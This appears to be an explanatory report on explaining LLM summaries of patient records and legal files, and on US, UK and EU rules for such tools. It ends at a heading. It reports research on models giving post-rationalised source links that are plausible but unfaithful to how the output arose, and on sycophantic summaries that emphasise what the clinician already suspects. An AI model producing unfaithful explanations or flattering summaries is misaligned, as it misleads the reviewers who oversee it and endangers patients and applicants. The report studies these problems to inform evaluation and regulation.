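# Explaining automated summaries of health and legal documents: requirements, tests and the risks of unfaithful explanations

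## What an explanation of a summary is, and how it can mislead

Automatic text summarisation uses software to shorten a long text while keeping its main points. Hospitals, care services, law firms and public authorities increasingly use large language models for this, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write fluent prose on instruction. The source is the document or set of documents that the model summarises, such as a patient's record, a consultation, a judgment, a case file or an interview transcript. A clinician, official, judge or lawyer then uses the summary to help make a decision. If that person is also meant to check the summary before using it, they are its reviewer. Many systems offer the reviewer an explanation: a link, a highlighted passage or a few sentences of reasons that purport to show where the summary came from.

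A summary may be unfaithful to its source, and its explanation may independently be unfaithful to what the system did.

### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. *A Comprehensive Survey on Process-Oriented Automatic Text Summarization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces extraction, the older approach, to the 1950s, when Luhn selected sentences by the frequency of their key words. Language models normally write abstractive summaries, although users can instruct them to quote.

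Rewriting can introduce statements that the source does not support, commonly called hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something a reader could not infer from it. More than 70% of the single-sentence news summaries in that study contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. These figures come from 2020 models, so they are more dated than the distinction.

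Copying text from the source is safer up to a point, but the resulting summary can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to check 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles, produced by 16 systems. The checkers found a problem in 30.3% of them. Many of the problems were phrases that depended on omitted text, such as a "that's why" without the reason. One summary of a story about Mount Everest joined two fragments so that more than 200 climbers seemed to have died cleaning up rubbish, when they had died trying to reach the top. In 4.9% of the summaries, the sentences were coherent together but still misled, for instance because the selection was one-sided.

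### What there is to explain

The reviewer most often wants to know where a statement in the summary comes from. A system can provide a source link, which points from the statement to the passage said to support it, or an attribution score, a number that estimates how much a part of the source influenced a part of the summary.

It is harder to explain why the system included one thing and left out another, because an omitted point has no sentence in the summary to attach a link to. For this, a system may offer a self-explanation, meaning reasons that the model itself writes for its output. These reasons need checking like any other text the model generates.

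"Explaining" can also mean showing how the model works in general. The survey *Explainability Meets Text Summarization* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) assigns this kind of explanation to developers who are debugging a model, and explanations of the output to end users. A nurse who needs to know whether a patient takes a certain drug has little use for an account of the model's inner layers, though an auditor might find one useful.

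### Two kinds of faithfulness

Summary faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what the summary states, so a summary can be perfectly faithful to a record that is mistaken.

Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what led the system to write what it wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Readers cannot tell whether a plausible explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may therefore be the worst case. They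 also doubt that any explanation will ever be completely faithful, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful explanations are instead of classifying them as faithful or unfaithful.

Two invented examples show how the two properties come apart.

A patient arrives in hospital taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the admission medicines list includes it. The patient then has a bleed, so the doctors stop the warfarin and write in the record that it may restart only after review. The summary reads "on warfarin" and links to the admission medicines list as its source.

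**Detention.** An interviewer asks whether the authorities ever detained the interviewee, who answers "no". Seventy-five questions later, the interviewee corrects this answer. The summary reads "denies detention" and links to the first answer as its source.

A reviewer who follows either link finds a passage in the right file that matches the summary, but a later passage overrides it. Following a link checks a statement against only one passage, and whether a summary is faithful depends on the whole source.

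Whether the link is a faithful explanation depends on how the system produced the words, which the screen does not show. The model may have taken "on warfarin" from the admission list. Or it may have written the words because the record mentions atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder for which doctors often prescribe warfarin, and a separate search step then looked for a matching passage. The table lists the possibilities.

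| | Explanation faithful: the linked passage led to the statement | Explanation unfaithful: something else led to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Summary faithful** | "Warfarin stopped after a bleed; restart only after review." The model used the doctors' entry, and the link leads there.<br><br>"First denied detention, later corrected this." The model used both answers, and the links lead to both. | The same line on warfarin, with the same link. The model filled in what usually happens after a bleed, and a search found the doctors' entry afterwards.<br><br>The same line on detention, with the same links. The model followed a pattern common in such interviews, and a search found the two answers afterwards. |
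| **Summary unfaithful** | "On warfarin", with a link to the admission list. The model used the list and gave no weight to the later entry.<br><br>"Denies detention", with a link to the first answer. The model used that answer and gave no weight to the correction. | "On warfarin", with the same link. The model guessed from the diagnosis, and a search found the list afterwards.<br><br>"Denies detention", with the same link. The model fell back on a stock phrase, and a search found the first answer afterwards. |

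Along each row, the reviewer sees the same words and the same link. The row matters most for the current patient, since a true summary with an unfaithful link does no immediate harm. The column matters to whoever builds, buys or audits the system, because a model that infers treatment from what usually happens after a bleed will be wrong about the next patient whose doctors decided differently, and its links won't reveal the problem. The repair also depends on the column. A model that relied on the admission list needs to handle the order of events better, while a model that inferred the answer from the diagnosis hardly used the medicines entries.

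*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar four-way scheme for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In the paper, post-rationalisation means that a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a document to fit. In one test, the researchers took short phrases that a model had cited and added them to other documents that gave the phrases no factual context. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The test used one model, Command R+, answering short questions, so it is not direct evidence about summaries of long files.

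Their definition also differs from the one above in a way that matters for records. They call a citation faithful if the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. A link from "on warfarin" to the admission list would meet both conditions if the model had used the list, regardless of the doctors' later entry.

### Why decisions raise the stakes

Mistakes in health and legal summaries can do serious harm, whereas a poor summary of a news story does little. Someone deciding about a patient or an applicant has often not read the source, because the summary was meant to save them from reading it. Staff then copy the summary into a discharge letter, a referral or a statement of reasons, where the next reader sees "on warfarin" without the link to the source. The patient or interviewee, who would notice the mistake soonest, seldom sees the summary before someone acts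 on it. Some harms cannot be undone, such as a second bleed or the return of a person to the country whose authorities had detained them. The one safeguard left is human review, which is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A link that seems to confirm the statement gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking.

However, people without an automated summary rarely read the whole file carefully. Rickman (2025) points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that electronic care records often span decades. Practitioners cannot realistically review everything in them, and people have suffered avoidable harm because staff did not know of important details in their records.

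Human authors make mistakes too. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison, one reviewer preferred the model's summary because it contained no invented medical history, which the reviewer had evidently found in the physician's. In another case, both summaries said the patient had a blood clot in a vein of the brain, which doctors had suspected at first but the final MRI scan did not appear to show. The physician and the model had both made the warfarin mistake of repeating an early entry that was later corrected. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians rated physician-written and model-written narratives of 100 hospital stays about equally overall, without knowing which were which. A fair test of a summarising system therefore compares it with what staff do now,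 which includes leaving some files unread.

### Accurate summaries that steer the reader

A summary can also mislead even when the source supports every line. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued this in a viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024. Many different summaries of the same record can be accurate, and there is no single right choice of what to include or in what order. They write that length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024).

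EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a small test in which Goodman and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the same discharge documents and prompt several times. The summaries differed in the conditions they listed and the parts of the patient's history they stressed. When the prompt asked for a summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, the result changed depending on whether the suspected diagnosis was heart attack or pneumonia. The researchers compare this to an eager assistant who tells the boss what the boss expects to hear. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) reports their worry that such summaries emphasise facts that fit what the clinician already suspects, and so make a wrong diagnosis more likely.

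One of their examples is a very small but plain error. A chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", which completes the textbook set of pneumonia symptoms.

The article argues from illustrations and does not measure whether clinicians decide differently depending on which summary they read. It calls for clinical studies of that question. Rickman measured how summaries differ by gender. He took written descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority, produced a second version of each with the person's gender changed, and had four models summarise both, so any systematic difference had to come from the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed none. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's physical and mental health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Care services allocate help according to need, so such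 a difference could change who receives it, although Rickman did not study actual decisions. Both were small models released in 2024, and the contrast between them is a reason to test the particular model on offer.

Source links would not have exposed the problem in Gemma's summaries, because the problem was what they left out, and each sentence could still rest on a genuine passage. A material omission is the absence of information that could have changed the decision. A summary can have one even when every statement in it is supported. For example, it might mention the patient's bleed and atrial fibrillation but not warfarin.

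Two studies, neither of which used patient records or case files, suggest that shifts of emphasis are common. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that framing, measured by positive or negative tone, changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases the summary relied too heavily on the beginning of the text, which in an interview would mean keeping the first answer and losing a later correction. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, often found more framing in news summaries by 27 models than in summaries by people, with higher rates on science and public health.

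### What researchers had tested by 2024, and since

Dhaini and colleagues surveyed work on making summarisation explainable and found 17 papers with 19 methods. Seventeen of the methods explain a single summary, and two explain the model's behaviour in general. Ten build the explanation into the model, and nine compute it after the summary is finished. The most common technique scores parts of the input by importance and usually displays the scores as highlighting. Dhaini and colleagues give the number of papers that use it as eight in one place and eleven in another. They remark that highlighting can show important words or sentences but gives little insight into how the model built the summary.

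The 17 papers were weak on evaluation. They used ROUGE eleven times. This score counts the words and short word sequences a summary shares with a pre-written reference summary, so it is a poor guide to the errors that matter here. If the reference reads "the patient is not on warfarin" and the system writes "the patient is on warfarin", every word of the wrong line also occurs in the right one. Seven papers had people assess the summaries. Only two had people assess the explanations, with panels of two and three experts, and most of the rest evaluated the explanations informally or not at all. The survey names only one dataset with reference explanations, a meeting dataset in which annotators marked the sentences that justify each summary. It singles out summaries of health and legal documents as a setting where such evaluation is crucial.

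The count depends partly on the search terms, because much relevant work goes under other names. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found 134 papers on models that cite, attribute or quote their evidence, 28 of them from 2023 and 96 from 2024. This literature is mainly about question answering, with less on summarisation. The citation leads to a whole document in 43% of the papers, to a paragraph in 40%, and to a sentence in only 12%. When a summary of a hospital file links only to a forty-page document, the link explains very little.

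Newer work tries to close that gap. *LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select any phrase in the output and see the source text behind it. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart failure patients that link key details to the original documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished reviewing the record faster and were no less accurate. This is good evidence that the links are useful, but not that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing the two. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighting, even though it does not reflect how the system reached its answer.

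*Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) reviews more than 40 studies of how to measure summary faithfulness and finds that the automatic measures agree poorly with human judgment. Explanation faithfulness is even harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe what the measure is supposed to capture. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next, and calls their validation an open problem.

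## Rules for summaries used in patient care

Any duty to explain a summary of a patient's record depends mostly on whether the law treats the software that produced it as a medical device. A device manufacturer must document what its product is for, how well it performs and how to use it safely. Makers of other software mainly have to satisfy the hospital or health service that buys from them. In 2026 the United States and the United Kingdom both eased their rules for such software, and the European Union postponed its most detailed explanation requirements.

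### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress took some software out of its reach by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if its intended function meets four criteria:

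1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
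4. It enables that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The independent-review criterion indirectly requires developers to explain their software's recommendations. A developer may sell software that gives no basis for its recommendations, but must then meet the requirements for medical devices. The explanation goes to the clinician, and the patient is not entitled to it.

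The agency's reading of the criteria is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. For independent review, FDA recommends that they give clinicians:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
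- the medical information it needs as input, with its relevance and the quality required;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input.

FDA wrote its expectations for recommendations, but a summary often makes none. The basis for a statement such as "on warfarin" is most naturally the patient's record. To review that basis, a clinician needs links to the relevant entries, a list of the documents the model read and a warning about any it could not read. General information about training data will not help the clinician find the doctors' later entry. FDA also expects the inputs to include all material information, so a summariser that reads the admission medicines list but not the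 later notes does not meet this expectation, however good its links are.

FDA comes closest to saying whether an explanation must be faithful, or only plausible, in an example about software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It classes that software as a device partly because the clinician cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". "Influenced" is a causal word, so a link that a search step added afterwards might not be enough. But FDA recommends no test of whether an explanation shows the real influences. It says only that some developers may need usability testing, which an explanation could pass by being clear and convincing, even if it is unfaithful.

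The guidance also covers automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them. A summary can cause either mistake. One that says "on warfarin" may lead a doctor to continue a dangerous drug, and one that leaves out the bleed gives the doctor no reason to ask about it. FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because urgency makes the bias worse. Clinicians making such decisions may also have no time to read even a good explanation.

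Urgency still matters under the criterion on independent review. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the 2022 version also mentioned time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations, and that the FDA has now dropped that line. Many readers took the change to mean that urgency no longer mattered.

### When a summariser counts as a device in the United States

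FDA lists patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the software functions that can support a clinician without being medical devices. Its examples include software that suggests assessments to carry out before discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up for the discharge papers. Neither is much like a language model that turns years of notes into a page of prose, so a buyer has to apply the criteria directly. For the patient whose doctors stopped warfarin after a bleed, the criteria would probably give the following results, though only FDA could confirm them.

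- A summary for a routine clinic visit states that the doctors stopped warfarin, and links to their entry. This is probably not a device, provided that the developer also supplies the general information FDA recommends.
- The summary adds a list of options for preventing clots and shows how the patient's details match the guideline behind each. This is probably still not a device.
- The summary recommends one particular drug. FDA normally regards a single, specific treatment output as a device function. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.
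- The summary is for an emergency team that must treat a bleed now. This is a device, because the team has no time to review its basis.
- The software also analyses the brain scan. This is a device, although software that only summarises the radiologist's written report may not be.
- The summary goes to the patient and recommends a treatment. This is a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

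The leniency towards single recommendations is new. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as a softer stance within an otherwise unchanged approach. For example, FDA applies it to software that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text.

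Developers can cross some of these boundaries by accident. FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and one of its device examples is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to find patients who are getting worse. A summary can report a single oxygen level as ordinary medical information, but a line such as "oxygen falling since midnight" may require pattern analysis, which would make the software a device. A chat box beside the summary adds another risk. Hardian Health points out that nothing stops users from asking an open-ended language model for a diagnosis, and that a single specific answer may count as a device output.

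Some summarisers may qualify for other exemptions in section 520(o), which cover administrative software, such as billing software, and electronic records that store or display the equivalent of a paper chart. The records exemption applies only if the software is certified and professionals created or reviewed the records. It does not cover software meant to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A tool that finds and displays entries can plausibly qualify, but a language model that selects entries by importance is closer to analysis.

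These rules depend on what the developer intends the software to do, so the wording of a product description can decide the software's legal status. Congress allowed the Secretary of Health to return decision-support software to device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's output.

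### Certified record software: duties that end on 28 December 2026

A separate American programme certifies electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria, and hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to disclose information about predictive decision-support tools and to manage the tools' risks. Since January 2025, certified software offering such a tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer maintains it.

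HTI-1 defined these tools as technology that supports decisions by using relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A summary that informs treatment is arguably an analysis, but software that only drafts a note fits the definition less clearly. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. A summariser that a hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

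ONC called these disclosures "model cards". They describe the summariser as a whole, so a hospital can use them to check whether the developer tested it on patients like the hospital's own, but they do not show which entry in a patient's record led to the words "on warfarin" in a summary.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the duties. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

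ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed, but it keeps the proposed cut to AI transparency requirements. The rule ends both the source-attribute and the risk-management requirements, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Both remain in force until 28 December 2026.

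ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (National Law Review, 2026). Low engagement is a fair criticism of showing 31 attributes to a busy doctor, but a weaker reason to withhold them from the hospital's buyers and safety staff, who have more use for them. The article adds that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws.

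### The United Kingdom: summarising alone does not make a device

British regulators have concentrated on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), NHS England's April 2025 guidance classed products that only transcribe as probably not medical devices. It classed products that use generative AI to summarise as probably medical devices, and suppliers had to register these with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

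The regulator took a different position on 29 July 2026. The MHRA (2026) does not treat a scribe as a medical device if its sole purpose is to transcribe, summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. It does regulate products meant to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention, and those that act without a clinician's review, for example by placing orders. The MHRA says this explains existing law and does not change it.

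In Britain, a scribe that only writes "warfarin stopped after a bleed" is therefore outside device regulation, but one that also suggests when to restart the drug is probably inside it. An American developer might keep the second product exempt by letting clinicians review the basis for the suggestion. British regulation depends on the product's purpose, so a good explanation does not change whether the product is regulated.

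The July guidance covers tools that record conversations. The regulator has no ready answer for a product that summarises twenty years of existing notes, so its supplier has to apply the general test of intended purpose.

For scribes that are not medical devices, MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* refers users to NHS England. NHS England's 2025 guidance told adopters to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks, assess data protection and set up monitoring. NHS England has since issued a third version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, consistent with the MHRA's position. It also keeps a registry of suppliers. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes the registry as self-certified: suppliers complete a standard assessment of digital products, provide supporting evidence and register with the MHRA where the device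 rules apply. NHS organisations should not rely on the registry entry alone, and NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells them to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do and whether it needs certification.

More duties to explain may follow. A National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026, and all 44 have since been accepted, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). These plans, which are not yet rules, point towards monitoring products throughout their use and towards model cards, which the United States is about to stop requiring.

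### The European Union: two laws, one of them postponed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prognosis or treatment. It contains no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its output. Software for storing, sending or simply searching records is not a device. Software that writes new summaries does more than this, but it still counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose.

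If a summariser is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A second bleed could kill the patient in the warfarin example, so a manufacturer could not assume class IIa. Other software falls into class I. Manufacturers generally declare for themselves that class I software complies, but an independent body must assess software in the higher classes.

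The class also determines whether the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act apply. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the Act if the device rules require an independent assessment. Summarisers in class IIa or above are therefore high-risk. Class I summarisers and those without a medical purpose are not high-risk by this route. A company that can truthfully describe its product as a documentation aid avoids both the duties for medical devices and those for high-risk AI.

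Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, here the hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording does not require every summariser to provide source links or to ensure that they are faithful.

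Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A hospital would struggle to show that it had met that duty if it allowed thirty seconds for each review, even if the summariser provided excellent source links.

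Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Both were due to apply to them from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the uses that the Act lists separately, which include some in justice and asylum, from 2 December 2027. Until August 2028, European hospitals depend on the device regulation, which already requires manufacturers to supply instructions on a product's purpose, performance and risks.

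### Who answers for a wrong summary?

Suppose that a hospital doctor signs a discharge letter that repeats "on warfarin". The family doctor renews the prescription, and the patient bleeds again.

The hospital doctor is the most obvious person to hold responsible. The MHRA states that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and verifying AI-generated summaries, and the American exemption likewise assumes that professionals rely on their own judgment. This is reasonable because the doctor knows the patient, owes the patient a duty of care and can still stop the mistake before the letter goes out. However, a doctor who checks every line against the whole record loses most of the time the summariser saves, and checking the link alone would not reveal this mistake. Experiments also give reason to doubt that reviewers catch such errors reliably.

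The hospital chose the product and decides how much time its staff have for checking. It can also notice patterns that an individual doctor cannot, such as thirty missed medication changes in a month, which point to a fault in the system rather than bad luck. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, reports that the MHRA, in its guidance, asks NHS boards to make sure they have proper clinical oversight, training and procurement. However, a hospital can test the summaries but usually cannot inspect the model, and a small practice may not have the staff even to test.

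The vendor can trace how the model came to write the line and can repair the fault for every customer at once. It also profits from the product and can insure against claims. But it never sees the patient and may not know that a particular hospital keeps its medication changes in scanned letters. It can reasonably refuse responsibility for a use that it told customers to avoid. That defence is weaker when the vendor has described the product narrowly to stay outside the device rules, knowing that doctors will use it for treatment decisions.

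The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that the British position wrongly places more of the responsibility on individual clinicians and NHS trusts when a summary is inaccurate or omits something relevant. Under a device framework, the supplier would have shared that responsibility.

Who pays compensation depends on contracts, negligence law and, in the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive, rather than on device rules. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injury from defective products without proof of fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so a European patient may have a claim against the vendor even while the AI Act's duties are on hold.

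The most workable way to divide responsibility is by what each party can control. A doctor should be responsible for errors that a reasonable check would have caught, such as a link to the wrong patient. The hospital should be responsible if it left no time for that check or ignored repeated reports of errors. The vendor should be responsible if the model regularly misses later corrections. This only works if someone keeps the summary, the model version and the documents the model read. Without these, a hospital will find it hard to show where an error came from.

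### Do lighter rules help?

Supporters of lighter rules want useful tools to reach clinicians sooner. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, expects the July guidance to speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools and give clinicians more time with patients. techUK argues that most scribes are administrative, and that treating them as devices was always a cautious, interim position. ONC expects developers to spend their savings on innovation. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) cites the health department's estimate that these savings will exceed $1.5 billion. Delay is also bad for patients, since staff without summaries often leave long records unread.

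Critics reply that nobody will then check the tools. The Royal College of Physicians points out that scribes also select what is important enough to include, which can influence care. It warns that weak regulation now could lead to a loss of confidence and much stricter rules later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use, that none is regulated as a device, and that the patient body Healthwatch England has found errors in drug names and diagnoses. In the United States, hospitals and other commenters warned ONC that providers would now have to verify products themselves.

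The critics are right about the gap, but the earlier, stricter rules had not filled it. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a search for scribes on offer to British clinicians in November 2025, when NHS England still considered summarising tools to be probably medical devices. The search found 118 products, nine of which explicitly claimed to be class I devices. A buyer could not have learned much from class I status, because suppliers generally assess their own compliance at that level. Rules that suppliers ignore or satisfy by self-assessment do little to identify a summariser that misses stopped medicines.

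That record is at least as good a reason to replace weak checks with better ones as to have fewer checks. The American savings estimate measures the cost of regulation, so it cannot show whether patients are better off. Someone still has to test whether summaries are faithful and whether reviewers notice when they are not, and for many products the buyer now has to do this. techUK notes that NHS trusts may still make device status a condition of purchase, and American hospitals can require in their contracts the disclosures that HTI-5 abolishes. Both can also ask for error rates on records like their own, which would be more informative.

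| Rule | Duty to explain | Who explains to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 520(o), independent-review criterion | Let the professional review the basis for recommendations, as a condition of staying outside device regulation | Developer to clinician | In force |
| US: FDA guidance on decision support | Describe purpose, inputs, development and validation; show patient-specific information and missing data | Developer to clinician | Final since January 2026; not binding |
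| US: HTI-1 source attributes | Disclose 31 facts about a predictive tool | Developer of certified record software to its users | In force until HTI-5 removes the duty on 28 December 2026 |
| UK: MHRA guidance on scribes | No device duties for tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes; device rules for tools that support diagnosis or treatment | Device supplier to user | Current since 29 July 2026; underlying law unchanged |
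| UK: NHS England guidance and supplier registry | Provide evidence to support purchasing and safety checks | Supplier to NHS organisation | Current; registry is self-certified |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Give instructions on purpose, performance and risks | Manufacturer to user | In force for summarisers that are devices |
| EU: AI Act, Article 13 | Make output interpretable; give instructions on accuracy, limits and oversight | Provider to hospital | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for devices |
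| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enable reviewers to understand limits, resist automation bias and disregard output; assign competent, trained reviewers | Provider and hospital to reviewer | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for devices |

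## Rules for summaries used by courts, officials and lawyers

No regulator approves legal summarisers in the way that device regulators approve some medical software. Whether anyone must explain a legal summary depends mainly on who uses it and for which decision. Three invented uses show how much the answer varies:

- A court's software builds an index of a bundle, the numbered set of documents that the parties give the judge.
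- A tool writes a pre-reading note, which tells a judge before the hearing what happened and what each side argues.
- A tool summarises an asylum applicant's interview and documents for the official who will decide the claim.

### The AI Act's entries for asylum and justice

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 7(c) covers systems intended to help public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is. Point 8(a), which Holistic AI's *Annex III* reproduces, covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The duties on instructions, transparency and human oversight for these systems are the same as for high-risk medical devices, but start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

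The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the European Commission interprets both entries. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

In the Commission's view, a tool assists a judge if it helps to research and interpret the law or to apply it, even if it never recommends a result. Software can assist with an asylum claim well before the decision, for instance by analysing what the applicant said at interview. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, so a promise that a human will check the output does not remove the tool from the list.

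The justice entry does not cover software for the parties' own lawyers. If a barrister and a judge ran the same software on the same bundle of documents, only the judge's use could make it high-risk.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider may exempt a listed system from high-risk status if the system is intended to do one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task.
2. Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
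3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
4. Perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their reliability or behaviour.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Digital Omnibus, simplified the paperwork, but a provider must still register an exempted system in an EU database and document its assessment before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask to see that assessment, and buyers should ask for it too.

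The Commission reads the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its examples include several kinds of summary. The AI Act Service Desk repeats these examples in *Migration, asylum and border control management* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the tool does | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Sorts an asylum file into fixed folders, without ranking or omitting anything | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
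| Shows word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Exempt, unless it judges whether the differences matter |
| Writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Finds discrepancies that bear on an applicant's credibility | High-risk |
| Builds a chronology from court evidence and finds passages in it | Outside the justice entry |
| Summarises published judgments in a public database | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
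| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript | May be high-risk |
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk |

### Is a summariser exempt?

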